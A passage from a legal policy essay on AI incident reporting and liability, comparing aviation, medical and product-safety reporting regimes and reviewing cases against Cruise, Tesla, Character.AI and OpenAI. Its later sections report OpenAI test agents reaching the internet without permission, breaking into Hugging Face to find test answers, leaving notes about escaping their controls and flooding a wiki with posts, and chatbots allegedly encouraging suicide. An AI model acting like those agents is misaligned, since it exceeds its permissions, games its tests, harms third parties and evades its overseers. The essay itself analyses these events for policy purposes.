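These researchers could study only breaches that had come to light, so their results do not show how many companies broke the law by not reporting them. Some companies did, including Uber. In 2016, hackers stole data on 57 million Uber users and drivers, and the company paid the hackers $100,000 and kept the theft quiet for about a year. The FTC was already investigating Uber over an earlier breach, and in 2022 a jury convicted Uber's former security chief, Joseph Sullivan, of obstructing that investigation and concealing a crime. A duty to report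 works better if the people who decide to hide an incident can be personally punished.

Data-breach laws show that a reporting duty can function even when reports lead to lawsuits. But a public notice would often be riskier for an AI developer than for a company whose data was stolen, because a patient hospitalised after following a chatbot's advice can show a loss, while many data-breach victims cannot. Investors may also punish disclosure, as they seemed to do in Solomon and Soltes's study of companies that disclosed SEC investigations. California, New York and Illinois avoid some of this risk by keeping critical safety incident reports from the public. As a result, victims do not learn from a report that they may have a claim, whereas people who receive a data-breach notice do.

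A duty to report also gives regulators less information than they need. A company can comply with a data-breach law by stating what happened and whose data was taken, without explaining which mistakes allowed the breach. Calder might report sixty injuries on time but avoid writing down why nobody ran the dosage tests. Aviation and medical regulators try to get such explanations by keeping some reports out of court.

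## Reporting systems that keep reports out of court

### Confidential reports from pilots

In 1974, an airline crew approaching Dulles Airport near Washington misunderstood its instructions, descended too early and barely missed a mountain. The airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines. Six weeks later, the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake, and all 92 people on board died. The crash led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

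The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first tried to collect such reports itself in 1975. Many pilots distrusted an agency that could also punish them, so NASA, which has no enforcement powers over aviation, took over in April 1976. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes the process. Two analysts screen each report within five working days. They may phone the reporter for details, and they alert the responsible organisation if they spot a hazard. NASA then removes all identifying details, sends the reporter a date-stamped strip as proof of filing and destroys the original. Reports of accidents and crimes are not protected, and NASA forwards them to investigators with the names attached.

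The FAA may not use these reports to punish anyone. If it learns of a violation in another way, it can still make a finding, but it waives the fine or licence suspension if the person reported the violation to NASA within ten days, the violation was inadvertent, and the person had no other violation in the previous five years. In *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, written while he directed the system, Reynard calls the ban on using reports "essential" but thinks a system might succeed without the waiver.

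The system received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023. The monthly number now generally exceeds 10,000, and the total has passed 2.3 million.

The best evidence that protection increases reporting comes from an earlier scheme for near misses between aircraft. From 1968 until the end of 1971, the FAA granted immunity to people who reported them, according to its *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1972). Industry leaders later told Congress that reports fell dramatically after the immunity ended, but they were campaigning to keep immunity when they testified. Eisenbraun (1980) writes in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* that reports rose about tenfold when NASA's system began. But the FAA's 1975 programme had also waived penalties and still attracted few reports, so pilots' trust in NASA may have mattered as much as immunity.

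Later growth in the number of reports is even weaker evidence of the protections' effect. The FAA narrowed the waiver in 1979, yet the number of reports has since grown many times over. The number fell by 39 percent between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic cut air travel but the protections stayed the same.

The FAA said that immunity had also prevented 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, a period in which it completed 324. At that time, one report protected everyone involved in an incident. The 1979 compromise limited the waiver to the person who filed the report.

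Some safety benefits are easy to identify. For example, two pilots reported that controllers near Las Vegas had sent them towards high ground at an unsafe altitude. NASA told the FAA, which changed its procedures. But NASA calls the number of accidents prevented "unknowable".

A similar system for AI could help an engineer at Calder who noticed the missing dosage tests before anyone took a wrong dose. It would not cover the sixty injuries, because they would count as an accident. It would also do little to change the company's incentives, because Calder fears paying damages rather than losing a licence, which is what pilots mainly fear.

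### Published conclusions that claimants cannot use

US law treats air crash investigations differently. In the late 1920s, the Commerce Department kept its crash reports secret, partly because officials feared that lawsuits based on them would ruin airlines and aircraft makers. According to Rosa (2018), in *Federal Accident Investigations*, that policy became untenable after a 1931 crash killed the football coach Knute Rockne and investigators gave conflicting explanations. In 1934, Congress required the department to publish the probable cause of every fatal crash but barred the reports from lawsuits. It also let investigators compel testimony.

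The ban, now 49 U.S.C. 1154(b), is worded to exclude every part of a National Transportation Safety Board report from damages suits. Since the 1960s, however, courts have generally let claimants use the investigators' factual reports and excluded only the board's conclusions about the cause. A bereaved family can therefore learn from the board what probably happened and use much of its evidence in court, but needs its own expert to prove the cause.

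Facts are harder to separate from conclusions when both appear in one document. The board has begun publishing reports that combine them, and in 2018 a federal judge in Louisiana struck out the whole of one twelve-page combined report. After a fishing boat sank off New Jersey and six people died, another judge barred the families' expert from telling the jury about any facts or conclusions based on the board's report. The case settled soon afterwards. A third court struck out a report and parts of an expert's statement despite the argument that factual information was admissible, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It*. An AI law that copied this rule would work better if it required investigators to publish facts and conclusions separately.

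Nobody has shown that the ban makes witnesses more candid. It has applied to all civil crash investigations since 1934, so researchers have no similar unprotected investigations to compare them with.

### Protected reports and apologies in medicine

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 lets hospitals send reports of errors to patient safety organisations. The law makes these reports privileged, so claimants generally cannot obtain them or use them in court. It does not protect medical records, bills or other original documents. In Calder's case, a similar law would protect the company's analysis of why nobody ran the dosage tests, but not the test logs.

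According to the law firm Mitchell Williams, the privilege generally does not cover information that state law requires a hospital to report, even if the hospital also sends it to a patient safety organisation. If an AI law copied this rule, the incident reports that California, New York and Illinois already require would get no protection.

The national database holds 3,087,813 reports dated from 2016 to 2025, according to the *NPSD Chartbooks* from AHRQ, the federal agency that oversees the programme. But many harmful events never enter hospitals' own records. TechTarget reports that federal inspectors found hospitals had failed to record 49 percent of the patient harm events they examined from October 2018. A 2012 report put the figure at 86 percent, but it looked only at incident reporting systems, while the newer one also counted events that hospitals had detected in other ways.

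Even when hospitals record an event, they may not report it to the authorities. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 recorded events in its sample, but hospitals had reported only five. The sample is small, but it suggests that a legal duty to report does not guarantee that hospitals will do so.

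HHS OIG's *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025) concluded that the programme "has fallen short" in improving patient safety nationally. Part of the problem may be that the organisations do not have to share the reports they receive. The first public summaries, in 2019, drew on about 15 percent of the organisations, according to AHRQ's *NPSD Dashboards* (2019). Millions of protected reports have not made the programme a success, and their number does not show how many reports hospitals would have written without the privilege.

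Apology laws provide a better test of whether keeping statements out of court reduces liability. Thirty-nine states and the District of Columbia have passed laws that stop patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence. Most protect expressions of sympathy but not admissions of fault. Legislators hoped patients who received an apology would be less likely to sue.

In *"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (2019), McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi tested the effect of state apology laws using eight years of claims data from a malpractice insurer that covered 90 percent of US doctors in one specialty. Because states adopted the laws at different times, the researchers could compare changes in claims in states that adopted them with changes elsewhere. Among doctors who did not regularly perform surgery, the laws increased both the chance of a lawsuit and the average payment. Among surgeons, they had no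 substantial effect on either.

McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi suggest that an apology can alert patients to a mistake they would not otherwise have noticed. Patients can then look for other evidence, even though they cannot use the apology in court. Surgical patients may be more likely to notice an error without being told. If this explanation is right, an AI developer that told its users about an incident could face more claims even if the law kept its statement out of court. The effect would probably be strongest for harms that people rarely notice on their own, such as a biased hiring decision.

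Offering compensation along with an explanation may work better. The University of Michigan's health system began doing this in 2001, and a 2010 study by Kachalia and colleagues found that new claims fell from about 7.0 to 4.5 a month per 100,000 patient visits. But the study had no comparison group, and malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan.

### Company reports about dangerous products

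Under the US Consumer Product Safety Act, a company must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission immediately if it learns that a product may have a dangerous defect. Section 6(b) of the act restricts what the Commission may then tell the public. Before naming a company, the Commission must usually take reasonable steps to make sure the information is accurate and fair, and give the company 15 days to comment.

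The rules are stricter for companies' own reports of defects. The Commission generally cannot release these reports unless it has begun formal action, agreed on a remedy with the company, obtained the company's consent or found that public safety requires disclosure. In *CPSC v. GTE Sylvania* (1980), the Supreme Court held that the section 6(b) safeguards also apply to freedom-of-information requests.

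Unlike the medical privilege, section 6(b) restricts the agency and does not give companies a general right to withhold their records from a court. A claimant who already suspects a defect can ask the judge to order disclosure, but parents who don't know that a product has injured other children may never bring a claim.

The Fisher-Price Rock 'n Play, a sloped infant sleeper, shows the danger of keeping manufacturers' names confidential. A warning about the sleeper mentioned only ten deaths. The next week, in April 2019, Consumer Reports linked it to at least 32 infant deaths, using data that the Consumer Product Safety Commission had accidentally released without removing company names. Within days, Fisher-Price recalled about 4.7 million sleepers.

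Confidentiality does not guarantee prompt reports either. In 2023, the exercise company Peloton agreed to pay about $19 million, partly for failing to report immediately that its treadmill could pull people underneath. According to the Commission, Peloton had received more than 150 reports of such incidents, including one about a child's death, before it told the agency. Because the law requires companies to report such hazards, the number of reports they file would not show whether confidentiality makes them more willing to come forward.

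### Proposals for AI

The three states with frontier AI laws already exempt critical safety incident reports from public-records disclosure, but a judge can still order their release. Some proposals would give the reports more protection.

**Confidential or anonymous reports.** Arnold and Llerena suggest letting developers combine incidents and remove identifying details, so that companies aren't punished for looking for problems. Developers could also send a short notice during an emergency and a fuller report later. But anonymity is harder to preserve in AI than in aviation, because there are far fewer frontier developers than pilots. A detailed account of the Hugging Face break-in would have identified OpenAI even without naming it. Arnold and Llerena also want to preserve public scrutiny, since outside experts helped work out what the break-in meant.

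A law can ban the use of a report in lawsuits without banning the use of the facts in it. A 2022 US law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure provides a model. It keeps required incident reports, and documents created solely to prepare them, out of lawsuits, but claimants can still demand other records. The EU protects leniency statements in a similar way.

Lawmakers could lower the damages owed by companies that report promptly, adapting the US limit on what a cartel member granted leniency owes the cartel's victims. But where only one company is responsible, its victims would bear the loss.

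The earlier example, in which Calder faced $50 million in damages, shows how these protections might work together. Staying silent would cost Calder $15 million on average. The table assumes that banning the report as evidence would reduce Calder's chance of paying damages after a self-report only from 60 to 45 percent, because the families could still use other evidence.

| Rule for companies that report | Expected fine | Expected damages | Total cost of reporting |
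|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | $2 million | 60% × $50 million = $30 million | $32 million |
| Ban on using the report | $2 million | 45% × $50 million = $22.5 million | $24.5 million |
| Damages halved | $2 million | 60% × $25 million = $15 million | $17 million |
| Both protections | $2 million | 45% × $25 million = $11.25 million | $13.25 million |

Calder would report only with both protections. If claimants can still get most of the facts, banning use of the report does little to reduce a company's exposure, so it may do little to encourage reporting.

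**Liability protection for certified conduct.** *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes protecting developers from injury suits if private bodies, authorised and overseen by the government, certify that they meet a heightened standard of care. Several such bodies could compete, which might produce better methods but could also let developers choose the most lenient one, a risk the proposal includes safeguards against. Certification would not have protected Calder, because the protection covers harm from users' misuse, and the patients used the chatbot as intended.

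The Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act, a bill that Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would instead protect developers that publish information about how their models work and perform. It would shield them from certain suits over errors when professionals, such as doctors or lawyers, use their AI products to serve clients. Unlike confidential reporting, the bill would give claimants more information while making it harder for them to sue.

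### What victims could lose

The main objection to protecting reports is that it denies injured people evidence and could let companies hide faults they already know about. Supporters reply that many reports would not exist without protection, so victims would lose nothing by being unable to use them.

In the example, this reply holds only if Calder would otherwise have stayed silent. In that case, its patients' expected damages would be $12 million without protected reporting and $11.25 million with both protections, so they would lose little and the regulator would learn about the fault. But if Calder would have reported anyway, the patients' expected damages would fall from $30 million to $11.25 million.

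The case for protection is therefore weaker where the law already requires a report and regulators can enforce that duty. Lawmakers could reduce the loss to victims by protecting only what a developer adds voluntarily, such as its own analysis of the cause. A report required under SB 53 can be very short, so a developer could add a lot.

Supporters also point out that victims can still obtain the underlying facts. That helps people who already know they have a claim and can afford an expert, but not a job applicant who never learns that faulty software rejected her. The 1934 aviation law partly solves this problem by requiring the government to publish its conclusions, even though claimants cannot use them as proof. An AI regulator could likewise publish what went wrong and which product versions were affected, while keeping the developer's account confidential.

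Lawmakers could copy the limits in existing systems to stop companies from hiding known faults. NASA's system does not protect reports of accidents or crimes, and the FAA does not waive penalties for deliberate violations. The medical privilege does not cover original records. With similar limits, Calder could not protect an old email about the missing tests by attaching it to a new report. Courts would still have to decide why each disputed document was created, which could make suits slower and more expensive.

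### Whether good records reduce liability

Developers would need confidentiality less if good records usually helped them in court. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue that thorough safety documentation reduces liability for responsible developers. In a US negligence case, the question is whether a company took reasonable care, and following common practice is not always enough. In 1932, a court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying working radio receivers, although few tugboats had them. A developer with detailed records could show that it followed a recognised standard, such as the US government's voluntary framework for managing AI risks, and explain its decisions.

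The evidence for this argument is limited. Kierans and colleagues rely mainly on work by Decker and Rauhut on security at nuclear sites. Judges, lawyers and insurers told Decker and Rauhut that good documentation could significantly reduce liability and make insurance easier to obtain. Their opinions matter because judges decide cases and insurers set premiums, but they are not evidence that companies with better records won more cases or paid less.

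Records can help or hurt a company in court. If Calder had a log of 4,000 successful dosage tests, it could use it as a defense. But if it had a message about managers skipping the tests to meet a launch date, the families could use that to prove negligence, and perhaps to seek punitive damages. Good documentation should therefore help careful developers more than careless ones. Even a careful developer may worry, though, because its engineers will record many risks that seem minor until one injures somebody.

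The benefit also depends on the type of claim. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, careful testing is not a defence if the product was defective, though test records could help show that it was not defective. Lacking useful records could also be risky, because courts presume a product is defective if its developer withholds evidence.

Some companies seem to expect records to hurt them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes firms that hid their own investigations. Such companies may be overestimating the danger, but the expectation still affects what they write down. A better test of the danger would compare damages and legal costs among companies that had similar incidents but had kept different records beforehand. Insurers may already have much of this data in their claims files.

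## What has happened in AI cases so far

Most official findings about AI accidents concern vehicles, because regulators were already licensing cars and investigating crashes. Chatbot cases have usually begun with a private suit. States then investigated or sued, and companies changed their products or settled before anyone ruled on fault.

### Cruise's incomplete crash report

On October 2, 2023, a car driven by a person in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over while she was still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

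The first impact would have been hard to avoid, and the human driver had caused it and fled, so the dragging was the strongest reason to hold Cruise responsible. The next day, Cruise staff played regulators a video of the crash but did not mention the dragging, and connection problems kept some officials from seeing that part. Cruise also left the dragging out of a written report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator.

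| Date | What followed |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying the company had misrepresented safety information |
| January 2024 | Cruise published an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel |
| May 2024 | News outlets reported that Cruise had settled with the woman, for between $8 million and $12 million |
| June 2024 | California's utilities regulator approved a $112,500 penalty |
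| September 2024 | Cruise signed a consent order with NHTSA and agreed to pay $1.5 million |
| November 2024 | Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report, and paid $500,000 to defer prosecution |
| December 2024 | General Motors stopped funding the taxi business |

The public penalties totaled about $2.1 million, so the reported private settlement was four to six times as large. Losing the permits probably cost Cruise more than either, because it could no longer run driverless taxis in its home city.

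The woman settled before any of the three penalties and before Cruise's admission, so she could not have used them to prove her case. She did have the DMV's public statement and the law firm's report. The admission would have been of limited use anyway, because it concerned the false report and not whether the taxi was defective.

Cruise is the best-documented case of an AI company telling regulators too little, but fear of damages does not seem to have been the main reason. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, an "us versus them" attitude to regulators and a preoccupation with correcting news stories that blamed Cruise for the first impact. It did not find that employees had set out to deceive anyone, though Cruise was paying the firm, so that conclusion calls for some caution.

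NHTSA could penalise Cruise because the agency's 2021 order required companies to report serious crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance within one day and to update the report after ten. A 2025 amendment extended the one-day deadline to five days. Cruise paid roughly 1 percent of the maximum penalty for a related series of violations, which was more than $100 million.

NHTSA publishes data from reports of self-driving car crashes, including the company's name, although companies can ask it to withhold their description of the crash as confidential. Someone hurt by a self-driving car can therefore look for similar crashes, whereas the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois keep incident reports from the public.

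### Regulators' warnings and the Tesla verdict

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. He bent down to look for a phone he had dropped, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

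McGee settled with Angulo and Benavides's family, who took Tesla to trial in federal court. In August 2025, the jury held Tesla one-third responsible. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* puts Tesla's share of the compensation at $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages.

The claimants had no binding official finding about this crash, so they had to prove a defect themselves. Tesla said it could not locate important data from the car, but the claimants' expert recovered it from the car's computer. A regulator with power to demand records might have obtained the data much earlier.

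Two federal agencies had criticised Autopilot more generally. In 2017, after an earlier fatal crash, the National Transportation Safety Board recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers restrict their systems to the conditions they had designed them for. Because this recommendation came before the Key Largo crash, it could help prove that Tesla knew of the danger. In 2024, NHTSA found a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. That finding could support a claim that the design was defective, but it came too late to show what Tesla knew in 2019.

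The ban on using the board's reports in damages suits might not have kept out the 2017 recommendation, because the ban covers suits over a matter mentioned in the report, and the 2017 report was about a different crash. But the jury gave no reasons for its verdict, so nobody can tell how much any regulator's view contributed to it.

Tesla had rejected an offer to settle for $60 million, according to Electrek (2026). Assuming Tesla expected to pay $243 million if it lost, and ignoring legal costs, refusing made financial sense only if it thought its chance of losing was below about 25 percent. In September 2025, a month after the verdict, Tesla confidentially settled two California suits over other Autopilot crashes. The verdict may have encouraged it to settle, but one of the cases was also close to trial.

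Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, finding that Tesla had raised no new arguments and that the evidence "more than supports" the jury's decision. Tesla appealed, and in July business groups filed a brief supporting it, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026). They argued that the verdict would make manufacturers liable for not adopting safety features that are not yet standard, and that the punitive damages were excessive. The first argument would matter to AI developers because many AI safety measures are also not yet standard.

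Even if the verdict survives, it may not bind Tesla in other suits. A federal court's judgment on a state-law claim in Florida normally has the same effect as a Florida court's, and Florida still applies the older rule that only the parties to a case can rely on its outcome.

California has come closer to producing a finding that private plaintiffs could use. The DMV accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". Tesla contested the charge before an administrative judge and lost, and in December 2025 the department adopted the judge's main conclusion. It gave Tesla time to change its marketing instead of suspending its licences at once. Once any court challenge is over, buyers who say the names misled them could ask a judge to treat that issue as settled. People injured in crashes would gain less, because they would still have to show that the name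 led a driver to rely on the system too much.

### Character.AI's settlements and bankruptcy

Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters, celebrities or therapists. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company in Florida over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. She alleged that its chatbots had drawn him into an exploitative emotional and sexual relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts. Garcia also sued Google, which had hired Character.AI's founders and licensed its technology.

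Her suit came before public enforcement and helped cause it. Several states began investigating Character.AI after she sued, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Their investigation "identified potential consumer protection and privacy violations", but a claimant could not use this statement to prove that the company had broken the law, because it describes the violations only as potential.

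In May 2025, a federal judge let most of Garcia's claims proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as constitutionally protected speech. Judges assume the plaintiff's allegations are true when deciding whether to dismiss a case, so the ruling did not establish why her son died. But it probably improved the settlement she could get.

Later that year, Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. In January 2026, it and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in other states on undisclosed terms. Kentucky sued Character.AI the same month, after the company had changed its product and reached these agreements without any finding against it. The suits, investigations and bad publicity overlapped, so it is unclear from the timing which of them persuaded the company.

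Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Its chief executive attributed its problems to "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* reports two offers for Character.AI's assets. Disney offered $20 million for a non-exclusive licence to Character.AI's technology and characters, and a company backed by an investment firm offered $10 million for the consumer platform and user data. The offers total $30 million, less than Tesla's $42.6 million share of the compensation for one crash. Character.AI may have cash and insurance as well, but it must also pay secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy.

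The bankruptcy affects injured people differently depending on how far their claims have got:

- **Families who have already received their settlements** will probably keep the money. A bankrupt company can sometimes recover payments it made in the 90 days before filing, but the families agreed to settle nine months before.
- **Families still waiting for payment, or still suing,** normally become ordinary creditors. The filing pauses their suits against the company, and they may receive only a fraction of what it owes them.
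- **Families with claims against Google** can usually continue those claims, because the pause does not automatically protect other defendants.

A finding against Character.AI would now do little for most claimants, but a finding that Google shared responsibility could help them much more. States can generally continue enforcement during a bankruptcy, but they can collect penalties only through the bankruptcy process. If the company is liquidated, bankruptcy law ranks penalties below victims' compensation, so penalties would not reduce what victims receive.

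The states have concentrated on protecting users' data. The proposed sale includes conversations from more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them belonging to children, according to Giella. The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed the terms, partly because the buyer would not have to honour requests to delete conversations. Some of those conversations may also be a family's best evidence. A court could protect both users' privacy and families' claims by ordering that most of the data be deleted but that records concerning a possible claim be preserved.

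### The suits against OpenAI

Private suits against OpenAI also came before most of the public ones. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued the company in San Francisco. Their *First Amended Complaint* alleged that ChatGPT had cultivated a relationship with him and drawn him away from people who could have helped. Other families then sued, including a mother who filed the *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) in June over the death of her child. Her complaint combines claims of defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death.

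*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that many of these cases are now in a coordinated proceeding in California. Coordination puts one judge in charge of shared questions, such as what OpenAI knew about the risks. The cases remain separate lawsuits, not a class action, so each family must still prove that ChatGPT contributed to their loss.

Florida's attorney general announced a subpoena in April 2026, after a gunman allegedly used ChatGPT before a mass shooting at Florida State University. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* reported both the subpoena and a new private suit by a woman whose stalker had allegedly used the chatbot. Florida sued on June 1, and ten more states had followed by mid-November.

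| Date in 2026 | Who sued | What the suit is mainly about |
|---|---|---|
| June 1 | Florida | Harm to users, false claims of safety and collection of children's data |
| October 13 | A mother and her two children, for a proposed class | Collection of children's data |
| October 14 | Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia, separately | False claims of safety, harm to children and adults, and rogue agents |
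| October 14 | Four individuals or their representatives, separately | Injuries that they blame on OpenAI's products |
| November 16 | California | Unsafe testing of advanced models and misleading statements about it |
| November 17 | Oregon | Danger to children and misleading parents |

All of these remain allegations. OpenAI says that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them.

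Florida's case against OpenAI is unusually broad. It has ten counts, including negligence, strict liability, fraud and public nuisance, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). The Attorney General also seeks damages on behalf of Floridians. If the state wins them, a court would have to make sure OpenAI did not pay twice for the same loss. Florida has also sued OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that he "personally directed" the design and safety policies of ChatGPT.

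The eight October complaints share lawyers and long identical passages, according to Bernard and Hendrix. The states mainly claim that OpenAI advertised safety it did not provide. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged suicide, violence and delusions and gave dangerous medical advice, which is close to what happened in the Calder example. Sharing lawyers saves the states money, but OpenAI must still defend itself in eight courts under eight sets of consumer laws.

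Oregon seeks $2.035 billion from OpenAI, according to *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (Duncan, 2026). At Oregon's maximum of $25,000 for each wilful violation, that would require 81,400 violations. The result could therefore depend as much on how the judge counts violations as on whether OpenAI broke the law. If each misled user counts as a separate violation, consumer laws can produce much larger penalties than SB 53.

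A state victory would help some private claimants more than others. If Oregon proved that OpenAI knew ChatGPT was dangerous for teenagers, families suing over a teenager's death could try to use issue preclusion to hold the company to that finding. A California win in its case about testing would help them much less. A judge could refuse to apply issue preclusion if cases in different states had conflicting results.

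Changes to the product could also limit what a finding proves. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026, and that the states' allegations may all concern events before then. Common Sense Media, which assesses technology for children, has said that some of the new protections do not work as intended.

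### From OpenAI's own account to the states' complaints

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, but it has become part of these cases because OpenAI published so much about it. The company gave a detailed account in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026):

1. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet without permission.
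2. In early July, heavy activity by agents caused an outage. Security staff repaired the affected system without realising how far the agents had got, and testing resumed.
3. From July 9, agents that could not solve their test questions looked for answers on outside services. They broke into Hugging Face over the following days.
4. On July 16, Hugging Face disclosed the break-in without knowing who was responsible.
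5. On July 19, OpenAI's monitoring detected unusual activity. The company connected it to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed its involvement on July 21.

OpenAI wrote that the incident "should never have occurred" and that it should have responded sooner to some early signals. The company had a system for monitoring models' reasoning but did not run it on these tests. The version it was using by August would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

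A court can generally admit these statements against OpenAI, and they could be very useful in a negligence suit. The signs in May suggest that OpenAI could have foreseen the danger, the unused monitoring suggests a precaution it could have taken, and the estimate of an earlier warning suggests the precaution would have worked. A regulator might take years to establish the same points.

The same post describes safeguards that OpenAI added afterwards. Courts usually do not let claimants use later improvements to prove negligence, because that might discourage companies from making them. But California does not apply that rule to strict product liability, so some claimants there could use both parts of the account.

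On August 4, two weeks after OpenAI disclosed its involvement in the Hugging Face hack, 15 attorneys general told it to preserve its records, including notes an agent had left for itself about escaping its controls (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). They wrote that, "based on facts already in the public record", OpenAI may have broken state and federal law (City & State PA, 2026). The demand could also help private claimants, because records that OpenAI keeps for the states will still exist when a claimant asks for them.

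Seven weeks after OpenAI published its full account, the eight states used it in their complaints. Bernard and Hendrix report that the complaints cite OpenAI's "own recent admissions" in a passage about agents that commit computer crimes or deceive people. Iowa added a separate count over the testing of autonomous agents. The other states use the incident mainly to argue that OpenAI's public assurances about safety were false. Idaho cited "disturbing cyberattacks" and a "plausible threat of civilizational collapse" among the consequences of the company's conduct.

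The incident is much weaker evidence in a suit over a suicide. It involved experimental models that lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public products. The company found that adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could make such behaviour more than 100 times less likely. A family could use the incident to argue that OpenAI repeatedly put speed before safety, but a judge might exclude it because it concerns a different system and a different harm.

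According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI admitted to the office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had not published that figure, which became public when the Attorney General sued. Private claimants do not have the underlying records, but they now know what to request.

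The complaint does not establish that all 80 cases were serious, and OpenAI said in October that its review had found nothing close to the July incident. But California alleges several other attacks, including one on foreign government databases that held sensitive health information.

California also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation, saying the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). If that is true, OpenAI was far more open in its own blog post than in its answers to an investigator. Concern about private suits could explain this caution, but so could concern about California's own suit or a dispute over what the subpoenas covered.

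Official accounts of the incident have sometimes differed from OpenAI's, and a trial could settle the differences. According to California, OpenAI has said it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, but OpenAI's August post says its own monitoring raised the alarm and it then notified Hugging Face. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says the company "released" an experimental model, although OpenAI describes the main model as internal only.

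### The incident OpenAI did not disclose

In early September 2026, outside researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had written about 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki for software developers. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not told the public about the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki incident for weeks and kept quiet while dealing with the Hugging Face break-in, according to a Reuters report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. OpenAI said it had treated the posts as an example of misalignment (behaviour its developers did not intend) similar to others it had already shared. A spokesperson denied that the legal team had discouraged an investigation.

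OpenAI also wrote that it was "past time for us to define standards" for sharing such incidents, according to Gizmodo. It promised to publish a framework within weeks and said it was working with dozens of regulators. OpenAI would decide what to promise in the framework, as companies do in those SB 53 requires. If OpenAI broke those promises, consumer protection law might let a state act.

The two incidents fit the prediction that disclosure attracts enforcement. OpenAI described the Hugging Face break-in in detail, and states used that description against the company. Arnold and Llerena had warned in July that as long as reporting is mostly voluntary, companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. But OpenAI may have had little choice about the first disclosure, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack. The second disclosure concerned wiki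 posts that nobody outside OpenAI had noticed and that had not caused a security breach.

This is still weak evidence that fear of lawsuits led OpenAI to stay silent. OpenAI says it saw one event as a security breach and the other as a research finding, which is plausible. Internal messages about the decision would be better evidence, and some may eventually be disclosed as a result of the states' demand to preserve records.

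### Meta's settlement with the states

In August 2026, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over harm to teenagers on Facebook and Instagram. The settlement ended a trial and resolved claims by nearly every state, and Meta agreed to stronger safety measures (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

The Meta settlement is a useful precedent for the cases against OpenAI because, in both sets of cases, states allege that the company designed a product to keep children using it, misled parents about safety and collected children's data without proper consent. Bernard and Hendrix suggest that the Meta settlement may have encouraged attorneys general to pursue more technology companies.

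The $18 billion settlement resolved the states' claims. A state generally can't give up a resident's own injury claim, so the settlement would not end families' separate lawsuits against Meta. Because the states' trial ended before a verdict, the families would have no verdict from it to use, but they could still use testimony and documents that had become public.

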